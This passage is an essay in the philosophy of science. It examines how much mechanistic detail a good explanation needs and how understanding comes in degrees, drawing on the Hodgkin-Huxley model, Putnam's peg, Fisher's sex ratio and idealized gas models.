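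Levy admits that Hodgkin and Huxley never explicitly set out the picture of independent gates. They did have some evidence for it. Warming an axon made the sodium conductance rise much faster but hardly changed its maximum, as one would expect if heat makes gates open sooner without adding new ones. They also wrote that sodium probably crosses at scattered "active" patches, with several ions passing through each. The picture was therefore more than a guess, but they could not have ruled out others in 1952.

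Levy agrees with Craver that the model doesn't explain why a gate opens when the voltage rises. Craver counts that as a gap in the explanation of the action potential, while Levy regards it as a separate question that the model wasn't built to answer.

### Functional analyses in psychology

The same disagreement arises about psychology, where researchers often explain an ability by breaking it into simpler ones, a method philosophers call functional analysis. Suppose a woman multiplies 27 by 14 in her head. A psychologist might propose that she multiplies 27 by 10, holds 270 in memory, multiplies 27 by 4 and adds 108 to get 378. This explanation describes a series of steps but doesn't mention the brain.

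Craver complains that some philosophers who favour functional analysis write as if any series of steps that gives the right output were an adequate explanation. The woman might instead have multiplied 14 by 25 and added 28, which also gives 378. A box labelled "memory" in a psychologist's diagram may also not correspond to anything in her head. Craver and the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini later argued that functional analyses are mechanism sketches, which become full explanations once someone identifies the parts of the brain that carry out the steps.

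One objection is that psychologists can often find out which steps a person takes without examining her brain. If the psychologist interrupts the woman halfway through and she has 270 in mind, she probably wasn't working towards 14 times 25. If she answers 278, she probably added 8 instead of 108. Evidence like this can turn a how-possibly account into a how-actually one, at least for the question of which method she used. It seems odd to call the account a sketch if it answers that question correctly and describing her neurons would add nothing to the answer.

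Craver's best reply is that we can answer more questions with an account of the brain. We could use it to predict what a stroke or a drug would do to the woman's arithmetic, while the list of steps could at most help us guess which errors to look for. That is a good reason to want neuroscience as well. But it shows only that the functional analysis is an incomplete account of how her brain does arithmetic, and the analysis could still be a complete account of her method.

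### All and only the relevant factors

Critics such as Levy thought mechanists were biased towards concrete detail, and some accused them of holding that more detail always makes an explanation better. Craver denies this, though he earlier defined an ideally complete description as one that includes everything relevant to every aspect of the phenomenon.

In 2020 Craver and Kaplan answered the charge by defining completeness relative to a contrast. An explanation of why one thing happened rather than another is complete if it includes all the factors relevant to that difference and no others. They call this "Salmon-completeness", after Wesley Salmon. By this standard, more detail makes an explanation better only if the detail is relevant to the contrast.

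Suppose two squid axons have identical membranes, but one is a quarter as thick as the other. In Hodgkin and Huxley's formula, an impulse's speed is proportional to the square root of the axon's radius, so if an impulse travels at 18.8 metres per second in the thick axon, it will travel at 9.4 in the thin one. The difference in thickness explains why the impulse in the thick axon travels at 18.8 metres per second rather than 9.4.

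An impulse travels more slowly in the thin axon because of how thickness affects the current. The impulse advances as current flows along the core of the fibre and charges the membrane ahead. In the thin axon, each millimetre of core has sixteen times the resistance, but there is only a quarter as much membrane to charge, so the current takes longer to bring the next stretch to its threshold. Both axons have the same kinds of channel, so knowing the shape of the sodium channel, however well, doesn't help explain the difference in speed.

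Suppose an experimenter raises the voltage across the membrane and holds it there. Sodium rushes in but stops within a few milliseconds, while potassium keeps flowing out. The thickness of the axon makes no difference to why the sodium current stops. Hodgkin and Huxley would answer that h falls, but h is just their name for the fraction of the sodium conductance that has not yet shut off. A better answer describes what blocks the channel. Craver gives the textbook picture of the time, in which a ball of protein on a chain swings into the pore. If someone cut the chain, the sodium would keep flowing. A complete answer would include the ball, the chain, the size of the pore and whatever makes the ball move into it after the voltage rises.

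The 1952 equations therefore contain most of what is needed to answer the question about speed, but they only sketch an answer to the question about sodium. That seems to settle much of the dispute between Craver and Levy. But Levy doubts that it helps to treat the disagreement as one about what needs explaining, because people can always ask a further "why?" or restate the question afterwards. He thinks the important issue is whether leaving out the channels' structure has an explanatory benefit of its own.

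The Hodgkin-Huxley model treats the nerve impulse as purely electrical, but a nerve also swells very slightly as an impulse passes, and gives off and reabsorbs a little heat. The model's equations leave out these effects, so its equation for current does not explain why the nerve swells. Even so, *Thinking About the Nerve Impulse* reports that people often consider the model a complete account of the impulse.

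### Difficulties with contrasts

The philosophers Matej Kohár and Beate Krickel sympathise with Craver and Kaplan's answer but think it needs repair. If the phenomenon is a contrast, it includes something that never happened, such as the sodium current continuing, and it is odd to say that a mechanism produces that. Each contrast would also have its own mechanism, so a few millimetres of axon would contain as many mechanisms as there are contrasts to ask about. And if an explanation is a mechanism in the world, it can't have gaps, so calling it complete tells us nothing.

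These problems are less serious if completeness belongs to descriptions. The axon then has one mechanism for the impulse, and the contrast determines which parts of that mechanism a description should include. This fits how scientists talk. Neuroscientists don't say they have found a new mechanism whenever someone asks a new question about the same channel.

We still need to work out which parts are relevant. Kohár and Krickel compare the actual mechanism with the most similar one that would have produced the alternative. To measure similarity, they adapt a method programmers use to correct spelling, which counts the fewest changes needed to turn one word into another. An axon whose sodium current didn't stop might differ from a real one only in lacking the ball, so the ball belongs in the answer. But the result depends on what we count as a single change, and so on how we divide the axon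 into parts.

In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, Franklin-Hall argues that mechanists have no good account of how to divide a mechanism into parts. She imagines someone who divides a neuron into four large chunks, from the end that receives signals to the end that sends them. A signal changes the state of the first chunk, which changes the second, and so on until the neuron releases its chemical messengers. This is a true description of organised parts that affect one another, but it seems hopeless as an explanation.

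Craver proposes several tests for whether a part is real. For example, scientists should be able to detect it in several independent ways and use it to change other things. They should also find that altering the part can alter what the whole does, and that setting the whole to work can change what the part does. Franklin-Hall shows that quarter-neurons pass all of these tests. Mechanists could say that the real parts are the ones scientists recognise, but she replies that this only reports what scientists do without explaining why they are right to do it.

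A better reply is that describing a neuron's channels explains things that dividing the neuron into quarters can't. Tetrodotoxin, the poison in pufferfish, stops an axon from firing by blocking its sodium channels. A description of the four quarters can't explain this, or why a drug that blocks potassium channels has a different effect. The difficulty with this reply is that if describing channels is better because it explains more, then describing atoms should be better still.

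### Where the demand for detail stops

Mechanists say that an explanation must describe the parts inside a system, not only its inputs and outputs. But if looking one level down improves an explanation, looking further down should improve it more, until we reach fundamental physics. Mechanists therefore need a reason to stop before that point, a difficulty Franklin-Hall calls the stop problem.

Textbooks may stop at proteins because people can't follow an explanation in terms of every atom. Franklin-Hall points out that those who think the best explanations are always physical can agree with that. But it doesn't show that an explanation in terms of proteins is as good as one in terms of atoms.

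Mechanists such as William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen reply that each level explains something different. Channels explain the impulse, the parts of a channel explain why it opens, and chemical bonds explain why those parts hold together, so an account of the bonds doesn't replace the account of the impulse. Franklin-Hall finds this reply attractive and close to what biologists do. But it requires explanations to stop one level below the phenomenon, and we can't identify that level without knowing which parts are the right ones. She argues that we can't apply the rule without an answer to her question about quarter-neurons.

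We can also decide where an explanation can stop by asking what contrast it has to explain. The laws of quantum mechanics are the same in thick and thin axons, so they can't explain why an impulse travels faster in one than in the other. The arrangement of atoms does differ, and it is relevant in the sense that an axon's thickness consists in how its atoms are arranged. But once we know the thickness and the electrical properties of the core and the membrane, the exact position of each atom makes no further difference to the speed. James Woodward has developed this point into a general account of when lower-level details become irrelevant.

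On this view, explanations stop at different depths. Potassium channels let potassium through thousands of times more easily than sodium, although sodium ions are smaller. Explaining this requires going down to individual atoms. In water, each ion is surrounded by water molecules, which it has to shed to fit through the narrowest part of the channel. The oxygen atoms lining that part are spaced so that they can replace the water around a potassium ion, but they fit a sodium ion poorly. If someone then asks why potassium ions are larger, the answer is that they have an extra shell of electrons, and explaining why electrons form shells takes quantum mechanics.

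## Whether leaving out mechanism can make an explanation better

Explaining why a channel lets potassium through more readily than sodium requires describing atoms. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that in other cases atomic detail makes an explanation worse. *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism* (Sober, 1999) retells Putnam's example. A wooden board has two holes, a round one 1 inch across and a square one 1 inch on each side. A cubical peg 15/16 of an inch on each side goes through the square hole but not the round one.

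Geometry explains this. A square's diagonal is √2 times its side, so the peg measures 15/16 × 1.414, or about 1.33 inches, from corner to corner. The round hole is 1 inch across in every direction, so turning the peg doesn't help. The same reasoning applies to pegs nobody has made. The largest square that fits in a 1-inch circle has sides of about 0.71 inches, so a 0.7-inch peg would go through and a 0.75-inch peg would not.

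The geometric explanation works only if the peg and the board are rigid, since a peg of soft butter would squeeze through. A molecular account could explain why wood keeps its shape, and Lugg's reply to Putnam quotes him as accepting that we can deduce the rigidity from the structure of the peg and board. But once we know that both are rigid, knowing the position of each molecule doesn't help us further explain why the peg sticks. Putnam held that a list of those positions either doesn't explain the result or is a "terrible" explanation of it, because it is so much less general. *Multiple Realizability from a Causal Perspective* (Ross 2020) quotes his remark that "there is not going to be a next peg" with exactly this molecular structure.

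Hardly anyone would want to read the list, but it is harder to say whether the list is a worse explanation or only a longer one.

### Strevens's procedure

Strevens has a method for deciding which details to leave out. Suppose a rock has broken a window.

1. List everything that physically influenced the window, in the terms of fundamental physics. The list includes the motion of every atom in the rock and the glass, and even the pull of the moon.
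2. Deduce from this list, together with the laws of physics, that the window broke. The deduction must run from causes to effects.
3. Remove any item that the deduction doesn't need. The moon's pull goes, because the rest of the list still implies that the window broke.
4. Make each remaining item as vague as the deduction allows. "A rock of 512 grams struck the glass at 14.2 metres per second" becomes something like "a hard object struck the glass with at least a certain momentum".
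5. Stop when any further cut would mean that the list no longer implies the breakage.

Whatever is left made a difference to whether the window broke.

An explanation can be too vague, however. "Either a rock or a sonic boom struck the window" is vaguer than the statement about the rock and still implies that the window broke, but it seems a poor explanation. Strevens excludes it by requiring what he calls cohesion, which means that the different ways a statement could be true must be close to one another in terms of fundamental physics. Impacts by slightly heavier and slightly lighter rocks meet this requirement, but a rock impact and a sonic boom are too different.

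It isn't clear how similar causal processes must be for Strevens to count them as close neighbours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case in which Billy and Suzy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Billy's rock shatters it just before Suzy's arrives. If "Billy's or Suzy's rock struck the bottle" were cohesive, Suzy's throw would help explain the shattering, though her rock hit nothing. Strevens therefore has to say that the two throws are not close neighbours, even if the rocks have the same mass and speed and follow almost the same path. Yet he counts aircraft wings of different materials and flexibility as close enough. Either judgement may be right, but he needs a principle that supports both.

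The philosopher Angela Potochnik objects that cohesion also counts against good explanations in ecology. Her example is the Lotka-Volterra equations, which describe how the number of prey, x, and the number of predators, y, change over time:

dx/dt = ax − bxy

dy/dt = cxy − dy

Without each other, prey multiply at rate a and predators die off at rate d. (The d in dx/dt and dy/dt only marks a rate of change.) The product xy reflects how often the two meet, while b and c measure how much those meetings reduce the prey and increase the predators. The two populations balance when y = a/b and x = d/c. If a = 1, b = 0.01, c = 0.001 and d = 0.5, that means 100 predators and 500 prey. Suppose the prey are insect pests, and a farmer's spray kills both species at a rate of 0.2. This lowers a to 0.8 and raises d to 0.7, so the balance moves to 80 predators and 700 prey. The equations explain why spraying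 can leave the farmer with more pests.

Ecologists apply the same predator-prey equations to lions and zebras as to spiders and houseflies, which have little in common at the level of fundamental physics. Strevens accepts that the equations are therefore not a deep explanation on their own. He considers them acceptable within what he calls a framework, in which ecologists take for granted that predators catch prey and set aside how. Potochnik replies that ecologists who use the equations don't seem to regard them as second-rate. Strevens could answer that they should, but he presents his theory as a description of how scientists actually explain things.

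Strevens is right that there is something puzzling about animals as different as lions and spiders following the same equations. But we can explain it without physics. With both animals, doubling the number of predators or prey roughly doubles how often they meet, and predators that eat more leave more young. These are the similarities the equations require, and animals can have them without being physically alike.

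### When coarse facts make fine ones irrelevant

Woodward's theory seems to favour detail. He counts an explanation as better the more questions it answers about what would have happened if things had been different. Critics, including Franklin-Hall, object that a description of every particle would answer the most questions, so by his standard it would always be the best explanation.

Woodward starts by fixing the effect to be explained. Suppose an experimenter sets a coarse variable, such as a gas's temperature, to a certain value. If no change in the finer details alters the effect while the coarse variable keeps that value, the details are irrelevant to that effect. Woodward calls this conditional irrelevance, and statisticians would say the coarse variable screens off the finer ones.

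If a box contains only two molecules of the same gas, their average pressure on the walls depends on the average of their squared speeds. If one moves at 100 metres per second and the other at 700, that average is (10,000 + 490,000)/2 = 250,000. If both move at 500, it is also 250,000, so the pressure is the same. Someone who knows that average can work out the pressure without knowing either molecule's speed.

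But suppose the box has a tiny hole, and we ask how soon a molecule will escape. The rate at which molecules reach the hole is proportional to their average speed, which is 400 metres per second in the first case and 500 in the second. They therefore reach it 25 per cent more often in the second case, although the pressure is the same. Once we know the average squared speed, the individual speeds make no further difference to the pressure, but they still affect how soon a molecule escapes.

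A description can also be too coarse. Ross discusses the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red. If it pecks at a scarlet card, saying it did so because the card was scarlet wrongly suggests that it would have ignored a crimson one. But if the pigeon had learned to peck only at scarlet, "because the card was red" would be the worse explanation. Only experiments with other cards could show which explanation is better.

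### Fisher's sex ratio

In many species about half of the young are male, even though a few males could fertilise all the females. The English statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher explained this in 1930 with an argument that leaves out almost everything about the animals.

Every offspring has one father and one mother. Suppose that 20 males and 80 females leave 400 offspring between them. The males average 400/20 = 20 offspring each, and the females average 400/80 = 5. A mother who bears ten sons can therefore expect 200 grandchildren, while a mother who bears ten daughters can expect 50. If a tendency to bear sons is inherited, it will spread and males will become more common. As they do, the advantage of having sons shrinks:

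| Males | Females | Offspring per male | Offspring per female |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 20 | 5 |
| 40 | 60 | 10 | 6.7 |
| 50 | 50 | 8 | 8 |
| 80 | 20 | 5 | 20 |

With too many males, daughters have the advantage and the population moves back the other way. Neither tendency spreads when the numbers are equal.

In 1983 Sober argued that this is not a causal explanation, because it shows that a population would have reached the same ratio from almost any starting point, rather than tracing the path that any population actually took. On Lewis's account it is still causal, since it gives some information about the population's causal history, namely that selection favoured whichever sex was rarer.

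Woodward's test also suggests that the explanation is causal, because changing some conditions changes the outcome, even though changing the starting ratio does not. If a son takes twice as much food to raise as a daughter, parents give up two daughters for every son. The population then settles at two females for every male, where a son leaves twice as many offspring as a daughter. The pattern of mating also matters. In some fig wasps, brothers compete to mate with their own sisters inside the fig, so extra sons add few grandchildren and mothers lay mostly female eggs.

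Fisher's argument leaves out how an animal's sex is determined. In humans it depends on whether the sperm carries an X or a Y chromosome, and in birds it depends on the egg. About half of human sperm carry each chromosome, which explains how each generation ends up with roughly as many males as females, but not why natural selection has kept the ratio there or why many birds have a similar one.

### Minimal models

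In *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014), Robert Batterman and Collin Rice use Fisher's argument as an example of a model that explains what very different systems have in common. Another example is a model of fluids in which identical particles hop between the points of a grid and collide according to simple rules. No real fluid is like this, yet on average the particles flow through a pipe much as water does, fastest in the middle and slowest by the walls.

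Batterman and Rice argue that sharing the features that matter isn't enough for the model to explain how water flows; an explanation must also show why the other features don't matter. Physicists can sometimes show this with renormalization, which averages over larger and larger regions to find out which differences between materials stop mattering at large scales. They have used it to explain why magnets and boiling liquids behave alike near certain critical temperatures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the features that still matter include the number of dimensions and the system's symmetry. Like Strevens's procedure, renormalization discards whatever makes no difference. But it gives a single explanation for physically very different systems, which his cohesion requirement seems to forbid.

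Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, gives an example from neurons. In 1948 Hodgkin passed steady currents into single nerve cells from crabs. Class I cells, as he called them, fired slowly when the current was weak and sped up smoothly as he increased it. Class II cells stayed silent until the current was stronger, then fired at a rate that hardly changed as the current rose. Researchers have since found class I behaviour in crustaceans, in rats and in most neurons of the mammalian cortex. These cells differ greatly. There are over 100 kinds of potassium channel alone, and a single neuron typically has more than a dozen kinds of channel.

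In 1986 the mathematicians Bard Ermentrout and Nancy Kopell found out why such different cells behave alike. In models of class I neurons, a rising current makes the resting state and the firing threshold merge and disappear, after which the cell fires again and again. Ermentrout and Kopell proved that every model that starts firing in this way can be transformed into the same equation:

θ′ = (1 − cos θ) + (1 + cos θ)r

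Here θ is an angle representing the neuron's position in its firing cycle, θ′ is how fast it moves round the cycle, and r is the input, measured from the point at which steady firing begins. If r is slightly negative, θ′ is zero at a certain angle and the neuron comes to rest there. If r is positive, neither term can be negative and they are never both zero, so the neuron keeps going round. Each cycle takes π/√r, so quadrupling r doubles the firing rate, and an r close to zero makes the neuron fire very slowly, as class I neurons do.

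Kaplan and Craver argued in 2011 that the variables in an explanatory model must correspond to the parts, activities or organisation of a mechanism. In this equation, θ doesn't correspond to any channel or current. Kaplan and Craver also dismissed appeals to shared patterns, and Ross quotes their remark that noticing a similar pattern in other systems "does nothing to explain" the original phenomenon. Ross replies that the shared pattern is what neuroscientists want to explain here. A description of one neuron's channels may explain why that neuron is class I, but it doesn't explain why thousands of differently built neurons are too.

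Craver and Kaplan's later idea of relevant completeness gives mechanists a better reply. If the kinds of channel make no difference to whether these cells behave alike, a complete explanation of why they do should leave them out. The equation also depends more on mechanisms than it seems to. Ross accepts that the equation alone might only describe how class I neurons behave. The explanation also needs the mathematical steps that derive the equation from models of individual neurons, and many of those models describe ionic currents as Hodgkin and Huxley did. Neuroscientists needed models that included the channels to show that their answer could leave them out.

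### The case for detail

Sober thinks Putnam mistook an explanation with too much detail for one that doesn't explain. He gives three reasons for valuing lower-level detail.

Sober's first point is that extra detail doesn't stop an account from explaining. It is a mistake to say that the peg won't go through the round hole because it is green, since the colour has no effect on whether the peg fits, but the molecules do. Putnam's defenders might reply that neither matters, since a peg of the same size and shape would stick whatever its colour or molecules. Sober answers that a fair test would also change the size while keeping every molecule the same, and because that is impossible, the test can't show that the size stops the peg and the molecules don't.

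Second, the details are the real causes. If smoking causes cancer, it does so because of particular chemicals in the smoke, so a scientist who identifies them learns why smoking causes cancer.

The third reason is that physics is causally complete, by which he means that

Pr(later event | physical facts now and higher-level facts now) = Pr(later event | physical facts now).

Once we know all the physical facts about a man, learning that he smokes doesn't change the probability that he will develop cancer. Sober derives this from an assumption that Putnam's side usually shares, that the physical facts at any moment determine all the others. A full physical description therefore screens off every coarser description. The reverse holds only for some effects, and it fails for cancer because knowing that a man smokes leaves out physical facts that affect his risk.

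Ross takes these reasons to mean that lower-level explanations are objectively better. Sober's stated conclusion is only that neither level is always better, and that choosing between breadth and depth is a matter of taste.

Bradley (2018), in *Should Explanations Omit the Details?*, argues that leaving out detail helps only when it adds information. He divides an explanation into a base, which states what happened, and a link, which connects it to the effect. Suppose Bob's cough annoyed an orchestra's conductor, but anyone's cough would have. "Bob coughed" is more informative than "someone coughed", but "if anyone coughs, she is annoyed" is more informative than "if Bob coughs, she is annoyed", because it covers more cases. The best explanation therefore mentions Bob in the base but not in the link. For Putnam's peg, the link would be that no rigid square peg with sides over 0.71 inches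 fits through a 1-inch round hole, and the base could describe every molecule.

Bradley's distinction shows why Putnam's geometric explanation is so useful, without implying that ignorance of molecules is a virtue. It also shows why some higher-level explanations are poor. If "poison" just means anything that disturbs an organism, then "he died because he took poison" leaves out the cyanide without providing a more general law.

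But Bradley gives relevance no role of its own, so his account seems to favour adding that Bob is left-handed. In a similar case from Clarke's *The Explanatory Virtue of Abstracting Away from Idiosyncratic and Messy Detail*, Eve hallucinated after taking over 1,000 milligrams of mescaline. She is also a lawyer, but including this in the explanation suggests that her job mattered. Clarke concludes that a true detail can make an explanation incorrect by conveying a false generalisation. Bradley could reply that a clearly stated link prevents the misunderstanding, since it would mention the drug and not the job. That would make the detail about Eve's job harmless, but it's hard to see how the detail would improve the explanation.

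### Smoking and lung cancer

Sober uses an example about smoking to defend lower-level detail. He imagines that all cigarette smoke contains one of two carcinogens, A or B, which are found nowhere else. Suppose 700 of 1,000 smokers inhale A, which gives each a 10 per cent chance of lung cancer, and the other 300 inhale B, which gives each a 20 per cent chance. We would expect 70 cases from A and 60 from B, or 130 in all, so the overall risk for smokers is 13 per cent.

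A woman who inhaled A has lung cancer. The probability of her illness is 13 per cent given that she smoked, and a more accurate 10 per cent given that she inhaled A. A and B may also tend to cause different tumours that need different treatments. As Sober says, the detail clearly makes the explanation of her illness better.

Ross objects that Putnam's argument was about kinds of event, but Sober tests it on a single event. If we ask why lung cancer occurs in this population, carcinogen A accounts for only 70 of the 130 cases, or 54 per cent, while smoking accounts for all of them if we ignore other causes. Removing A from cigarettes would prevent 70 cases, but persuading everyone not to smoke would prevent all 130. She faults the explanation that cites A for explaining too little, not too much.

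Ross is right about an explanation that cites only one carcinogen, but Sober could cite both. "They inhaled A or B" covers all 130 cases, and including the risk from each chemical shows that B is twice as dangerous, which a regulator would want to know. Fodor and Putnam's followers complain that such a list obscures what the cases have in common. But an explanation can include both the list and the fact that both chemicals come from cigarettes.

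Whether the list improves the explanation depends on the size of each risk. If A and B both carried a risk of 13 per cent, smoking would screen off the difference between them, so knowing which one someone had inhaled would not help to explain who fell ill. It might still help to explain how the smoke damages lung cells.

### Which disagreements remain

Several of these disagreements are about which question to answer. Putnam asked why the peg doesn't fit, and a materials scientist might ask why it doesn't bend. An oncologist with one patient needs to know about the carcinogen, but someone planning a national health campaign can do a lot by knowing about smoking. Kaplan and Craver wanted to explain how a particular neuron works, while Ross wanted to explain what many neurons share. Both answers in each pair can be true, and neither is a poor version of the other.

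Fixing the question doesn't settle whether unnecessary detail makes an explanation worse. We could calculate from a list of the peg's molecules that the peg will stick, but a reader could check every line of the calculation without noticing that any peg wider than 0.71 inches would stick too. A list that leaves this out is a poor explanation. If someone adds the geometry and says that only size, shape and rigidity matter, the list is only tedious. Sober allows for this when he suggests that an ideally complete explanation might include the large-scale explanation, the small-scale one and the connection between them. Leaving out the molecules helps because it shows which facts matter, but a longer explanation could also say which ones do.

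Strevens and Batterman also disagree about what counts as an explanation, even when they ask the same question, such as why physically different systems follow the same pattern. Strevens requires the systems to be closely similar in their fundamental physics, while Batterman wants a demonstration that their physical differences don't affect the pattern. The predator-prey equations and the work on critical temperatures favour Batterman, because in both cases scientists can explain the shared pattern without finding the similarity Strevens requires.

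## Understanding that comes in degrees

A firefighter tells a small boy that faulty wiring burned down his house. The firefighter is right and the boy believes him, so the boy knows why the house burned down. But he has no idea how wiring could start a fire, and if someone asks what would have prevented it, he can only say "better wiring". Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, cites this as a standard case in which a person knows why something happened without understanding why.

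An electrician can explain much more about the fire. Where a wire has worked loose, the current heats the poor contact it passes through. The heat in watts is the square of the current in amps times the contact's resistance in ohms. A current of 10 amps through a 1-ohm contact gives off 100 watts, as much as an old-fashioned light bulb, in a space smaller than a pea. Halving the current would cut the heat to 25 watts. Tightening a screw would have prevented the fire, but a new fuse would not, because a fuse melts only when the current is too large, and here it was normal.

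The philosopher Alison Hills lists six abilities that mark understanding why. Suppose that q is the reason why p is true. Someone who understands why p can, at least to some extent:

- follow another person's explanation of why p;
- explain why p in her own words;
- conclude that p, or probably p, from the information that q;
- draw the matching conclusion in a similar case;
- give q as the reason when told that p;
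- give the right reason in a similar case.

The boy has the fifth ability and perhaps the third, since he may now expect any house with faulty wiring to burn. He lacks the abilities that involve similar cases. Unlike the electrician, he will not suspect a loose contact if a neighbour's plug is warm and brown at the edges.

Philosophers disagree about what these abilities are. Sullivan, in *Understanding*, reports that many epistemologists take them to show that understanding is a kind of know-how. She argues that we use the same abilities whenever we know that something is so. The philosopher Kareem Khalifa similarly holds that they amount to the reliable thinking needed to know a correct explanation. On either view, the electrician understands why the house burned down. She needs to know part of the mechanism, because if she didn't know about the hot contact, she could say no more than the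 boy. She doesn't need to know the physics of electrons that explains why a current heats metal.

### Distance from the maximum

The philosopher Christoph Kelp measures understanding against a maximum, which is knowing everything about a phenomenon and how all of it fits together. Everyone who knows less understands the phenomenon to a lesser degree, depending on how far their knowledge falls short.

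On Kelp's account, people can understand a house fire even though nobody has maximal understanding of one. "She understands the fire" is true if her knowledge comes close enough to the maximum for the tasks that matter in the conversation. It can be true of the electrician, who understands the fire well enough to rewire the house. A fire scientist can also be right to say that the electrician doesn't understand it, because the scientist has a harder task in mind, such as working out how long the wall smouldered before it burst into flames.

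Wei gives a similar example. A child who says that the sun's gravity keeps the earth going round may count as understanding why the earth orbits the sun, but not in a university seminar, where the standard is higher. A student who meets the seminar's standard may still not meet that of astrophysicists. Wei builds a formal logic around a scale taken from Khalifa, which runs from minimal understanding through everyday and scientific understanding to an ideal. Meeting a higher standard implies meeting every lower one, and ideal understanding means meeting them all, however high they go. The first level is roughly knowing why something is so, and the second also requires an explanation of why the first explanation works. The boy knows that the wiring caused the fire, and the electrician also knows that a hot contact connects the wiring to the fire.

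Suppose a ranger knows that lightning, arson, a campfire or a power line started a forest fire, but not which. "One of those four" is an explanation of a sort, and it's true whichever of them started the fire. Under one of Wei's rules, this vague explanation gets a lower grade than the one that names the cause.

Neither Kelp nor Wei provides a way to measure the distance. One person may know forty facts about a fire but see few connections between them, while another knows ten and can connect them all. Kelp's definition mentions both breadth and connection, but we can't tell from it which person is closer to the maximum. Wei lets users of the logic decide what makes one standard higher than another.

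The philosophers Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski hold that how much a person understands depends on how many what-if questions she can answer correctly, and how precisely. Siegel, in *Scientific Understanding as Narrative Intelligibility*, objects with an example adapted from Lewis. Lewis writes a letter of recommendation for a candidate, and the candidate's grandchildren exist because of it. That sounds baffling until we learn that the letter got the candidate a job at Cornell, where the candidate met a future spouse. Suppose we learn instead that Lewis admired the candidate's dissertation, that the letter went by post, and that a member of the hiring committee admired Lewis. Siegel argues that this version lets us answer just as many what-if questions as the Cornell one, but leaves us as puzzled as before.

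He himself thinks we understand an outcome when we grasp how each event bears on it, as we do when following a story, and he adds that mechanistic explanations are often good at showing this. But the example is an objection only to measuring understanding by counting the what-if questions someone can answer. The extra facts in the second version concern how the letter came to be written and how the committee received it, while the puzzle is how a letter leads to grandchildren. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski could reply that some what-if questions matter more than others, and that the important ones here are about what happened after the letter arrived. They would then have to say how to weigh the questions, which is as hard as measuring Kelp's distance.

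### The ideal gas and the value of false models

Kelp defines understanding in terms of knowledge, and nobody can know something false. Yet scientists learn a great deal from idealized models, which they know to be false. A physicist who assumes that gas molecules never collide is idealizing, because she assumes something untrue rather than just leaving the collisions out.

In the simplest model of a gas, the molecules have no size and don't attract or collide with one another. From these assumptions and Newton's laws, physicists can derive the ideal gas law. For 44 grams of carbon dioxide at 27 °C in a 25-litre container, the law gives a pressure of 99.8 kilopascals. The equation Johannes van der Waals published in 1873, which allows for the molecules' size and attraction, gives 99.4. For the same gas at the same temperature in a half-litre container, the ideal gas law gives 4,990 kilopascals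 and van der Waals's equation gives about 4,000.

The philosopher Catherine Elgin holds that such models give us understanding even though they are false, because they are "true enough" for the purpose and draw attention to features that real gases share. She thinks false beliefs that people sincerely hold can give understanding too. A seven-year-old who thinks humans descended from apes understands human origins better than a classmate who thinks we descended from butterflies, even though a biologist would say that humans and today's apes share an ancestor that was not, strictly speaking, an ape.

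Henk de Regt, a Dutch philosopher of science, also denies that understanding requires a true theory. He holds that scientists need a theory that is intelligible to them, meaning they can see roughly what follows from it without calculating. A student who can see from the motion of the molecules that heating a sealed container must raise the pressure understands gases in a way she wouldn't from just putting numbers into pV = nRT.

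Strevens and Khalifa tie understanding to correct explanation. Strevens holds that understanding why something happens means grasping a correct explanation of it. He argues that such an explanation can include a false assumption if the assumption indicates that some factor makes no difference. For example, physicists who assume that gas molecules never collide are in effect saying that collisions don't affect the pressure. This is true of a thin gas, because colliding molecules exchange momentum without changing their total momentum, so the average push on the walls stays the same. Khalifa also accepts that idealizations are useful, but requires the explanation a person ends up with to be at least approximately true.

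The carbon dioxide is a harder case for Strevens, because the molecules' size and attraction to each other do make a difference, even in the large container. He can reply that they make no difference to whether the pressure roughly doubles when the volume halves, which is usually all anyone wants explained. That reply fails for the half-litre container, where the ideal gas law overestimates the pressure by about 25 per cent, and someone who relied on the model would misunderstand the gas.

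The speed at which smells spread is a good test of whether the false assumption that gas molecules never collide does any harm. Gas molecules at room temperature travel at hundreds of metres per second, but scents take much longer to cross a room than that speed implies, as the Dutch scientist Christophorus Buys Ballot pointed out in 1858. The German physicist Rudolf Clausius replied that molecules collide so often that they make little headway. A student who believed that molecules never collide could explain the pressure in a tyre but not why perfume spreads slowly, while a student who treats the assumption as a convenient simplification can explain both.

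Elgin is therefore right that people can understand a good deal with a false model, but much of that understanding depends on true beliefs about where the model fails. Strevens and Khalifa seem closer to the truth about physicists, who don't believe that molecules have no size. Their view is less convincing about the seven-year-old, who does believe what she says. Khalifa can call her belief approximately true, but it's hard to say how false a belief can be and still count as approximately true, or as "true enough" in Elgin's sense.

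### Understanding without explanation

Lipton thought that people can understand why something is so without having an explanation. One of his examples is an orrery, a clockwork model of the solar system. From the earth, Mars sometimes appears to stop and move backwards against the stars. Someone who watches an orrery can see that this happens as the earth overtakes Mars on the inside, even if she couldn't put it into words. Lipton held that an explanation is something a person can state, so he thought she understood the motion without having an explanation.

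Strevens replies that the viewer does grasp an explanation, and that grasping one doesn't require being able to state it. They hardly disagree about the viewer, because Lipton uses "explanation" to mean a statement, while Strevens uses it to mean the causes that the statement describes. Höhl also argues in *Scientific Understanding* that understanding and explanation are inseparable in science.

Lipton also uses an argument from Galileo. Suppose heavy stones fall faster than light ones, and we tie a light stone to a heavy one. The light stone should hold the heavy one back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should also fall faster. Since it can't do both, stones of different weights must fall at the same rate, ignoring air resistance. Lipton thought we can see from the argument that this has to be so, but not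 why.

In a third example, gamblers have fixed a boxing match so that Baker will lose to Able on purpose in the tenth round. In the fifth round, Able knocks Baker out with a lucky punch. The fix didn't cause the knockout, so it doesn't explain how Able won, but anyone who knows about it understands that Able was going to win anyway.

A defender of Strevens can say that neither of these last two examples explains why something happened. Galileo's argument gives us a reason to believe the stones fall together, and the bribe shows how easily the match could have gone the other way. This seems right about the boxing match, but less clearly right about Galileo's argument, because many people who follow it feel they have seen why weight makes no difference. They have at least learned that one plausible alternative contradicts itself, though they still can't say why gravity pulls harder on a heavier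 stone by exactly the amount needed for it to keep pace with a lighter one.

### The gears test

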